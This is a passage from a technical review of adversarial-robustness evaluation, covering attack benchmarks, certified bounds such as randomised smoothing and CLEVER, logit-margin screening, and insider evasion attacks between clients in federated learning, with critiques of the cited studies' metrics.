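New attacks usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, but those papers use different models, software and computing budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. The comparison used four ImageNet models and five CIFAR-10 models, including one undefended CIFAR-10 model and one that obscures its gradients. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, this limit also covered the search for the smallest successful budget.

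Nobody knows the true distances for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image as the reference. They then compared the area under each attack's robust accuracy curve, $A_a$, with the area under the reference curve, $A_*$:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

$\rho(0)$ is the accuracy without an attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result for every image.

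An attack can have a high optimality score despite large relative errors on fragile samples. Suppose three correctly classified samples have best distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and an attack finds 0.3, 0.6 and 2.6. The curves end at $\varepsilon_0 = 2.0$, so the area under each is the average distance, with 2.6 counted as 2.0. The areas are 0.90 for the reference and 0.97 for the attack, which gives an optimality of 94% even though the attack overestimated the most fragile sample's distance by 50%.

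The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the five models. Success means the attack found an adversarial example of any size.

| Attack | Norm | Success | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | L2 | 100% | 92.9% |
| APGD | L2 | 100% | 92.9% |
| FMN | L2 | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | L2 | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepFool, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | L2 | 84.9% | 32.3% |
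| APGD, targeted | L-infinity | 100% | 97.6% |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 86.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | L-infinity | 98.3% | 46.8% |

The Foolbox version of DeepFool succeeded on nearly every image but was among the worst attacks at finding small perturbations. It can serve as a quick first pass, but its estimates should not be used alone. When combined with a search over budgets, the fixed-budget attack APGD did as well in L2 as the best minimal-perturbation attack.

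The software mattered as much as the choice of attack. In the L1 norm, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox version starts from five random points instead of one, which uses up the allowance before the search reaches small budgets. On ImageNet in the L-infinity norm, the original APGD scored 39.1%, compared with 97.0% for the version in another library. The original used cross-entropy and the other version used a loss based on logit differences, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that cross-entropy was the weakest of the seven losses they tested.

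Three implementations crashed under certain conditions. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that robustness certifications based on flawed attacks may be invalid, and they mention the European AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a federation, two hospitals that use different libraries could report very different distances for identical images on the same global model, so they should agree on the attack, the software and its version.

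No single attack reached 100%, which suggests combining several. Scionis and colleagues tested this in 2026 with seven minimal-perturbation attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts its own radius, and with variants that used random restarts and chosen target classes. A greedy procedure divided 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among these attacks. At each step, it made the addition that most increased average optimality per extra pass. The procedure chose the allocation using 17 robust models, and the researchers tested it on 13 others.

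With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 new models in L1, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L-infinity. The L2 combination already matched or beat it on 12 models with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single budget. AutoAttack does not return distances, so Scionis and colleagues reconstructed its curve by interpolating between ten budgets. Small differences, such as 99.75% against 99.62% on one L-infinity model, may therefore not be meaningful.

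The L2 combination left out DDN, one of the two best L2 attacks in *AttackBench*. An attack adds little to a combination if it does well on the same samples as the others. Some of the chosen attacks used only 100 or 200 passes. More computation still helped, and L1 optimality for one CIFAR-10 model rose from 96.6% to 98.8% when the computation allowed was tripled.

These scores measure how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation found so far, so a better attack added later could lower them all. A lower bound on the true distance is needed to cap how far above it an estimate could be.

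### Exact verification

Exact verification can prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged (active) and replace negative ones with zero (inactive). For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear, and a solver can calculate whether the decision boundary lies within the budget. The solver has to account for every pattern that can occur within the budget. If 30 units could be either active or inactive, there are up to about a billion patterns, although good solvers rule out most of them in groups.

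Consider a network with a single input $x$ and two units:

$$h_1 = \max(x+1,\,0), \qquad h_2 = \max(2x,\,0), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2.$$

The classifier predicts "positive" when the score $s$ is above zero. At $x = 0$ the score is 1. An exact solver treats the two sides separately. The score is $1 - x$ to the right, reaching zero at $x = 1$, and $1 + x$ to the left, reaching zero at $x = -1$. The distance from $x = 0$ to the boundary is therefore exactly 1.

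A faster method calculates a range for each unit and combines the worst cases. Within a budget $\varepsilon$ below 1, $h_1$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ and $h_2$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, so the score is at least $1 - 3\varepsilon$. This proves safety only for budgets below 1/3. That bound is valid but only a third of the true distance, because $h_1$ is lowest when $x$ decreases and $h_2$ is highest when $x$ increases, and $x$ cannot do both at once. In deep networks, this kind of underestimate can grow from layer to layer.

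Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that exact verification methods will finish given enough time, but in practice work only on networks of up to about 100,000 activations. Methods based on relaxations are faster and more conservative, but they still work poorly on large transformers and on WideResNets, a type of network that Xiong and colleagues used in their federated experiments. A federation with a small model for tabular records might be able to verify its samples exactly, but one with a large image model probably could not.

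### CLEVER's estimated bound

A lower bound can also be calculated from how fast the logit gap can close. If the gap between the predicted class and a rival is $g$, and it shrinks by at most $L$ per unit of distance anywhere nearby, the boundary with that rival is at least $g/L$ away. However, $L$ is hard to find, and Ngnawé and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can compute it for neural networks in general.

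CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates $L$ instead. It computes the gradient of the logit gap at many random points around the sample and extrapolates from the largest norms. For a gap of 2.0 and an estimated maximum of 4, the score is 0.5. If the sampling missed a narrow region where the gradient norm is 8, the gap might close faster than estimated, and the guaranteed distance would be only 0.25.

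Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and argues that gradient masking distorts CLEVER's estimates just as it distorts those from attacks. For example, rounding the input to a few brightness levels makes the model's output change in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would then estimate that no change to the input alters the predicted class and return the largest score its settings allow, even though the decision boundary may be close.

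*On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that the method uses logits, which avoids vanishing probabilities, and that its random points will probably reach beyond a locally masked region. The first point holds for the rescaled linear model, where CLEVER would find 200/500 = 0.4. The second cannot restore a guarantee, because the random points will only probably reach that far. The paper also acknowledges that layers without a derivative remain a problem and treats them separately. CLEVER scores may still help rank samples, but they cannot support a claim that a particular sample is safe.

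### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for large networks by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and predicts the most frequent class. Suppose this class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. As Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, set out, no L2 perturbation smaller than

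$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, researchers assume the worst case for the runner-up, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, it is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. For example, the sample (1, 1) lies 0.4 from the global model's boundary. With $\sigma = 0.25$, about 94.5% of its noisy copies stay on the positive side. The corresponding standard normal quantile is 1.6, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4.

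The true probability is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from a finite number of noisy copies. Alfarra and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the class and 100,000 to bound $p_A$, with a 0.1% risk that the bound is wrong. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the lower bound is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8 times $\sigma$. For the sample (3, 4), whose true distance is 4.0, the certified radius with $\sigma = 0.25$ would be at most 0.95. More noise raises this limit, but the network then has to classify noisier images.

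A client that certifies 500 samples by smoothing runs the network about 50 million times, compared with 50,000 gradient evaluations for DDN. But smoothing needs only predictions, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result, and a hardware shield that hides gradients from the client, such as PELTA, would not prevent the calculation.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Suppose an image lies 0.05 from a thin region where the original network predicts another class, and 90% of its noisy copies keep the original prediction. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is 0.32, yet an attack on the original network can succeed at 0.05. Both figures are correct, but they describe different classifiers, so they cannot be lower and upper bounds on the same distance. Getting both bounds requires attacking the smoothed classifier, which means averaging over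 noisy copies at each step. The certificate protects users only if the federation deploys the smoothed classifier, and each prediction then takes many runs of the network.

### Certified radii in federated training

Alfarra and colleagues applied smoothing to federated averaging with a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They divided the data at random among the clients and trained for 45 rounds with two local passes each. They certified 500 random samples per client and reported certified accuracy, the share of samples that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. They certified robustness to rotations and translations as well as to changes in pixel values. For rotations and translations, the radius limits the size of the movement.

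With four clients, training alone could produce an accurate and robust model. With 10 or 20 clients, each of which had less data, federated training improved certified robustness to rotation by over 20%. The gap between the best and worst clients was also much larger when they trained alone. This suggests that a small data holder may get larger certified radii by joining a federation, but the 20% figure is for rotations, so it does not show how much L2 distances would grow.

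In personalisation, each client continues training the finished global model on its own data. In one experiment, ten clients first trained a global model on images without added noise or movement, then personalised it using the kind of change they wanted it to resist. This improved certified robustness to pixel changes, rotations and translations. For small changes, the personalised models clearly outperformed models that clients had trained alone with the same kind of change from the start. For large changes, the two did about equally well with ten clients, but the personalised models did better with 100.

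A further experiment mixed local and global models throughout training. Each client minimised

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on its own data, $\theta_i$ its parameters and $\bar\theta$ the average over all clients. A small $\lambda$ keeps the client close to the average. Nearly every value tested gave more certified robustness than ordinary federated training. For rotations and translations on CIFAR-10, the best was 0.1, the smallest, and robustness fell as the local models moved away from the global one. Other values were best for some other kinds of change.

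All these experiments divided the data evenly among clients. Alfarra and colleagues expect larger differences between clients when the data are heterogeneous, but they did not test this. With personalisation, each client has its own smoothed classifier, so a certificate for an image at one client does not guarantee the same image's robustness at another.

### Logit margins as a cheap substitute

The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is a measure of robustness that takes much less computation than an attack, because the model computes the logits for every prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if ranking samples by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the robust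 samples from the others.

A linear model with two classes is always margin-consistent, because each sample's distance to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the same number. In a deep network, the logit gap can close faster around one sample than around another, so the sample with the larger gap may be closer to the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of sample pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A value of 0.74 means that about 87% of pairs agree. They also used the logit margin to detect non-robust samples, those with an L-infinity distance of at most 8/255. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust sample has a smaller logit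 margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many robust samples the method wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the non-robust ones.

| Models | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the CIFAR-10 models | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| All 13 CIFAR-100 models | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
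| Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

The method failed on the last two models. Both come from work on enlarging boundary distances directly during training, which may have disrupted the link between those distances and the logits. This cannot be the whole explanation, since another model by Ding and colleagues, trained for L2, had a $\tau$ of 0.66. For each of the two failed cases, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict distances from the model's internal features, using 5,000 examples with attack estimates. This raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62 and cut false alarms to 51% and 33%.

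The "true" distances in this study were estimates from the FAB attack. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the robust accuracy that these estimates imply with AutoAttack's result. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. This supports the estimates near the tested budget, but the comparison can't reveal a perturbation that both attacks missed.

The evidence for using logit margins comes from robustly trained models, so it may not apply to the many federated models that have had no adversarial training. Clients with personalised models also cannot compare their logit margins directly, because multiplying the linear model's parameters by 100 multiplies every margin by 100 but leaves all distances the same. In a model with weak margin consistency, the strength of the link between margin and distance varied considerably between classes, so a threshold set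 by one client may not suit another that holds different classes.

A client can attack a few hundred samples to check whether its model's logit margins rank them in the same order as the distances the attack estimates. In most of the models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, 300 attacked samples were enough to set a threshold that predicted robust accuracy on the full test set to within two percentage points on average. The client can then use the logit margin to screen the remaining samples, which requires only one prediction per sample.

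A recent medical study shows why the comparison should include actual boundary distances. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise five subtypes of lung cancer in 143 tissue slides. They report a Kendall correlation between logit margins and distances in the network's internal feature space of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, and describe this as empirical support for their model's robustness. But for a given pair of classes, the feature distance is the logit gap divided by a constant, so the two can agree closely whatever the distance to the boundary in image space. They report no image-space distances. The drop in correlation, equivalent to a fall from 94% to 82% of pairs of samples in the same order, is also a reason to test margin consistency on samples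 that the model has not trained on.

### Ranking samples with upper and lower bounds

One argument for measuring with attacks is that many uses need only a ranking, not a guarantee. A hospital that wants to review its most fragile images first only needs to know which ones they are. If an attack overestimates every distance by 20%, the order stays the same. Certificates take a lot of computation for large networks and can be loose enough to distort the order, for example when many samples reach the maximum radius that randomized smoothing can certify.

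Attack estimates can still rank samples by robustness when the errors are similar across samples. But masked gradients or a local minimum can affect the estimate for one sample and not another, which can change the order. Running several different attacks and checking whether they agree on the order gives some protection, though not against a perturbation that all of them miss.

An upper and a lower bound together can settle a comparison. Let $\hat r$ be the attack estimate and $c$ the certified radius, both for the same classifier and norm. If

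$$\hat r(x_1) < c(x_2),$$

then $x_1$ is certainly the more fragile sample, because its true distance is at most $\hat r(x_1)$ and that of $x_2$ is at least $c(x_2)$. With randomised smoothing, "certainly" is subject to the small risk that the certificate is wrong. The table gives an invented example.

| Sample | Certified radius | Attack estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
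| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Sample 1 is more fragile than the other two, since its attack estimate of 0.18 is below their lower bounds of 0.25 and 0.30. The order of samples 2 and 3 is uncertain. Sample 3 appears more fragile from the attack estimates, but the true distances could be 0.26 for sample 2 and 0.44 for sample 3. The bounds also limit the attack's error to 0.08 for sample 1 and 0.35 for sample 2.

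Further work can then focus on the pairs whose order is still undecided. Sample 2 is more fragile than sample 3 if a stronger attack finds a perturbation of 0.28 for sample 2, and less fragile if a tighter certificate for sample 2 reaches 0.46. Clients that share a global model can make such comparisons without exchanging their images, because each needs only the attack estimate and certified bound for the other's sample.

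## How much a shared model helps one client attack another

A client that holds the victim's model can look for the shortest path across the model's decision boundary. An outsider has to choose a direction using a surrogate model, and that direction usually crosses the boundary farther from the sample. The ratio of the two distances is the insider's advantage on that sample. If the nearest point on the boundary is 0.5 away and the outsider's direction crosses it at 1.5, the insider needs a perturbation one third as large.

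Experiments on federated models have mostly counted how many samples an attack fools within a fixed budget. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They call an evasion attack by one client on another an internal evasion attack, and give the example of a spam filter that many mail users train together. A malicious client writes a message that gets past its own copy of the filter, then sends it to the other users. The attack takes place after training and on the client's own machine, so nobody can detect it during training.

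### Internal and external attacks on three datasets

Kim and colleagues trained models for 40 clients with non-IID data. They used CIFAR-10, CelebA (a collection of celebrity photographs), and a set of real and fake news articles. For CelebA, they combined four yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling and wearing a hat, into 16 classes. The input to the news classifier was a list of numbers that BERT, a language model, computes from an article.

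The experiments compared three training methods. Federated averaging gives every client the same model, local training gives each client a model trained only on its own data, and a personalised method called FedEM gives clients related but different models. Every client attacked every other client using PGD with ten steps of size 0.01 and an L2 budget of 4.5. The outside attacker used a separate model, trained by federated averaging from a different random seed.

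| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Under internal attack | Under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | Shared | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | Personalised | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | Shared | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
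| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Fake News | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The insider has the victim's exact parameters and, as expected, fooled the shared model on every sample. The outsider did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but failed on 13% of the CelebA samples and 25% of the news articles. With personalised models, both attackers did worse on the image datasets, and the insider's success rate was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than the outsider's across the three datasets.

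On CelebA with local training, the outsider did slightly better than the insider. A model trained on one client's photographs may be a poor guide to another client's model. But the difference is only three points, and the standard deviations Kim and colleagues report (0.23 and 0.21) measure the spread between clients, not how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

The outsider in this experiment also had an unusually good substitute for the target model. The only difference Kim and colleagues mention between the two models is the random seed, so both probably learned from the same data. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred much less well from standard surrogates trained on one or two clients' data. The two-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore compares an attacker that has the target model with one that has a very similar model, and is little evidence of how well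 an outsider would do if it had to collect its own images.

### What a budget of 4.5 hides

The usual L2 reference budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues' budget of 4.5 is nine times as large if they used that scale. If they first divided pixel values by a standard deviation of, say, 0.25, their budget corresponds to about 1.1 on the original scale, a little over twice the reference. Neither their paper nor the documentation of their code, *pFedDef v1* (Kim, 2022), states the scaling. The documentation describes the budget only as the magnitude of the projection in PGD, and the data handling comes from the earlier FedEM code. Readers would need to check the code before comparing these results with a common benchmark.

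On either scale the budget is far above the average of 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner needed on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every sample fails at such a budget, whoever attacks. Consider three invented samples:

| Sample | Boundary distance (insider) | Distance along the outsider's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

At a budget of 4.5, both attackers succeed on all three samples and seem equally strong. At 0.5, the insider succeeds on two and the outsider on none. The distances show, without requiring a choice of budget, that the outsider needs three to four times as much perturbation as the insider. Kim and colleagues could have measured these distances with the models they had already trained.

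The CIFAR-100 results show the same saturation. With 50 clients, all three training methods were 29% to 34% accurate without an attack and 1% to 4% accurate under attack by either an insider or an outsider. The personalised models were 3% accurate against the insider and 2% against the outsider, so on this dataset the experiment detected no insider advantage and hardly any benefit from personalisation.

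According to the published formula, the attack on the news articles could never use its full budget of 4.5. Each PGD step changes every input value by at most 0.01, so ten steps change it by at most 0.1. The standard versions of BERT produce 768 or 1,024 values per text, which limits the L2 norm of the change to about 2.8 or 3.2. The attack also altered BERT's output directly, while a real attacker would have to find an article that produces the altered values, and such an article may not exist.

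### Why local models look robust

Local models have the highest accuracy under internal attack on both image datasets. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy fell only from 0.38 to 0.33. But a model with an accuracy of 0.38 is of little use and has little accuracy to lose. In the extreme case, a model that labels every image "cat" has no decision boundary, so no perturbation changes its predictions, and its accuracy under attack equals the share of cat images.

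The two accuracies also come from different samples. Kim and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's data $D_v$. For accuracy under attack, they used altered versions of the attacker's data $D_a$:

$$A_{a \to v} = \frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_a} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_v(x+\delta_a(x)) = y\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}_v$ is the victim's prediction and $\delta_a(x)$ is the perturbation that the attacker computed on its own model. When clients hold different classes, the victim may misclassify many of the attacker's unaltered images. Some of the failures in $A_{a\to v}$ are then ordinary errors, so the drop from 0.38 to 0.33 isn't due to the attack alone. Counting only samples that both models classify correctly, as Li and colleagues do in their transfer rate, would exclude these errors. In the shared-model rows, the attack must have caused almost all of the failures behind the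 zeros, because the model classified 93% of all clients' images correctly before the attack.

### Inter-boundary distance

Kim and colleagues also measured how far apart two clients' models are, which comes closer to a per-sample distance. Inter-boundary distance, a measure that Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares where two models' decision boundaries lie along the same line. First choose a direction from the sample $x$ towards some other point $x'$:

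$$d = \frac{x'-x}{\|x'-x\|_2}.$$

For the legitimate direction, $x'$ is the nearest data point with a different label. For the adversarial direction, it is an adversarial example made on one of the two models. Then find how far the sample must move along $d$ before model $h$ changes its prediction, and do the same for model $h'$:

$$N_d(h,x) = \min\{\varepsilon > 0 : h(x+\varepsilon d) \neq h(x)\}, \qquad I_d(h,h',x) = |N_d(h,x) - N_d(h',x)|.$$

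For the sample (1, 1) in the toy federation, the distance between the crossings for client B's model and the global model depends on which direction one uses. Along client B's direction, the crossings are at 0.82 for B's model and 0.55 for the global model, a distance of 0.27. Along the global model's direction, they are at 1.14 and 0.40, a distance of 0.74.

The absolute value also discards the sign of the difference, which matters most for an attack. If B attacks the global model, its perturbation of length 0.82 passes the global boundary at 0.55, so every such attack transfers despite the gap of 0.27. If someone uses the global model to attack B, a perturbation that just crosses a global boundary at 0.40 falls 0.74 short of B's boundary. Reporting the victim's distance minus the attacker's, with its sign, would distinguish these cases.

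The table gives the CIFAR-10 averages, including those for the defended models described below.

| Models | Legitimate direction | Adversarial direction | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| Local | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |
| Shared, adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised, adversarial training | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Local, adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

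Identical models have identical boundaries, so the zeros follow from the definition. The other values fit the attack results for undefended models. Personalised models are closer together than local ones, and attacks between them succeed more often.

These distances are surprisingly large, though. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 distance between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image is about 55. Moving an image by 24 would change each value by about 0.43 and destroy the picture. Either the inputs were on a larger scale or the search ran far outside the range of valid images, which the definition allows. In both cases, a few distant crossings can dominate the average, which does not show how many samples have a crossing within 4.5.

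### Gradient alignment

The second measure compares the two models' input gradients, the directions in which their losses rise fastest. Kim and colleagues describe it in words, saying that a lower value means the gradients are better aligned. Their published value for identical models is 0, so the figures could be the angle $\theta$ between the gradients in radians, or $1-\cos\theta$. The cosine itself, which is the ratio $R$ from the earlier discussion of surrogates, would be 1.

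If the reported values are angles, the personalised models differ by about 45 degrees and the local models by about 75 degrees. Assuming a flat boundary, an attacker then needs 1.4 times the shortest perturbation with personalised models and 3.9 times with local models. If the values are $1-\cos\theta$, the cosine is 0.22 for personalised models, and the attacker needs 4.5 times the shortest perturbation. For local models the cosine would be −0.31, so an alteration that raises one client's loss would tend to lower another's. Angles are more plausible for models that learn the same task, but the choice matters because the extra perturbation needed with personalised models is 40% if the values are angles and 350% if they are $1-\cos\theta$.

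### pFedDef

FedEM, the personalised method, assumes that each client's data are a mixture of a few hidden distributions. Kim and colleagues used three. The clients jointly train one component model per distribution, and client $c$ predicts with a weighted sum,

$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m(x),$$

where the weights $\pi_{c,m}$ are its own shares of the three distributions and add up to one. Training alternates between two steps. Each client first estimates which distribution each of its samples came from, then updates its weights and the component models. The server averages the component models over all clients and sends them back.

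pFedDef, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, adds adversarial training to FedEM. In their main experiments, each client replaces half of its training samples with PGD examples made on its current model, and refreshes them at intervals. Some devices may be too weak to make that many. The remaining clients then make more, following the objective

$$\min_{F}\ \sum_m \left| \sum_c F_c\, n_c\, \pi_{c,m} - G \sum_c n_c\, \pi_{c,m} \right| \quad \text{with } F_c \leq R_c.$$

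$G$ is the desired share of adversarial samples, $F_c$ the share that client $c$ actually makes, $R_c$ the largest share it can make and $n_c$ its number of samples. For example, suppose two clients have equally many samples and the same mixture, $G$ is 0.5, and the first client can make no adversarial samples. If the second made only 50% of its samples adversarial, 25% of all samples would be adversarial. If it can make 70%, the total rises to 35%. The algorithm finds the shares by raising one client's share in small steps as long as the objective falls.

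The next table compares pFedDef with adversarial training by each client alone and with federated adversarial training, in which clients train a single shared model partly on adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy without attack | Under internal attack | Under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
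| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Shared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | Local | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Shared | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The shared rows contain the study's clearest sign of an insider advantage. On CIFAR-10, an outsider lowers accuracy by 3 points and an insider by 50. Adversarial training seems to have moved many samples far enough from the boundary that the outsider's direction no longer reaches it within the budget, while the shortest path still does. However, the outsider appears to have attacked with a model that had no adversarial training. Li and colleagues found that transfer improves when the attacker trains its surrogate the same way as the target, so an outsider who also used adversarial training might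 have narrowed the gap.

pFedDef's advertised relative gain of at least 60% comes from the internal attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rises 18 points, from 0.30 to 0.48. The relative gain is 94% on CelebA and undefined on the news articles, where the baseline is zero. On CIFAR-10, pFedDef loses 14 points of ordinary accuracy and 15 points against outsiders. On CelebA it loses no ordinary accuracy and 8 points against outsiders. A federation that trusts its members but not its users would do better with the shared model on both image datasets.

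Kim and colleagues argue that adversarial training combined with personalisation pushes clients' models further apart, because the adversarial inter-boundary distance rises from 4.48 to 32.7. A simpler explanation is that adversarial training moves both clients' boundaries seven times as far from a sample and leaves the angle between them unchanged, which would also make the gap between the boundaries grow sevenfold. Gradient alignment hardly changed, rising from 0.78 to 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.5 between clients. The samples may thus have gained most of their protection by lying farther from each boundary, which would also help them against an attacker who has the victim's exact model. Measuring white-box distances on each client's own model would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues report only attacks that cross from one model to another.

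pFedDef also takes more work than training a shared model. Each client trains and transmits three component models instead of one, and making adversarial examples takes several gradient computations per sample. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off beyond a 30% share of adversarial samples and five PGD steps, so cheaper settings than those in the table may do almost as well. FedEM is not necessarily compatible with aggregation rules that discard suspicious updates. And there is a simpler alternative: when clients started from the shared adversarially trained model and continued training on their own data, its resistance to internal attacks rose to a level similar to pFedDef's, although too much local training eventually lowered ordinary accuracy.

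### Several clients attacking together

Clients with different personalised models have more information together than any one of them has alone. Kim and colleagues tested this with up to three attackers, each holding data mainly from a different hidden distribution. The attackers perturbed the same image separately and averaged their perturbations. Adding attackers made the attacks more successful against FedEM but made little difference against pFedDef.

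This test may understate the threat because averaging perturbations can shrink them. If three perturbations of length 4.5 point in perpendicular directions, their average has a length of 2.6. Unless the attackers scale it back up, they use little more than half of their budget.

A single insider can also do better than either test assumes. The server sends all three component models to every client, so the insider lacks only the victim's mixture weights. With three components, that leaves two unknown numbers, and varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives only 66 combinations to try. The insider may not need the weights at all. If a perturbation makes the same wrong class score higher than the true class in all three component models, every weighted sum of them also ranks the wrong class higher, and the attack works on every client. Such a perturbation is usually larger than the shortest one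 for a particular victim. Its size, measured for each sample, would give an upper limit on how much protection secret weights provide.

Two clients with nearly the same mixture weights have nearly the same model, so an attack between them is close to white-box. When Kim and colleagues made the data more alike across clients, FedEM's resistance to internal attacks fell, although pFedDef's rose. A client that wants to know its own exposure needs the result for attacks from the client with the most similar mixture weights, because that result could be far worse than the average over all pairs.

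### Attacks between hospitals

Two studies of medical images test attacks by insiders in a small federation. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), three clients trained a convolutional network for 50 rounds. The tasks were to recognise two kinds of brain tumour, meningioma and glioma, on MRI scans and to find cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Each client in turn played the attacker and used its copy of the global model to alter 100 of its own test images. The clients and the server added noise for differential privacy, so the clients' copies of the model differed slightly.

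The companion study, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), tests an attacker who saves perturbations during training. In the last five or ten rounds, the attacker computes a perturbation for each test image on the current global model and carries it into the next round. After training, the attacker starts an ordinary attack from the stored perturbation. The table shows the share of predictions that changed, averaged over all three clients, at an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

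| Images | Accuracy without attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | One step from the stored perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Glioma | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 70.6% |
| Lymph node tissue | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

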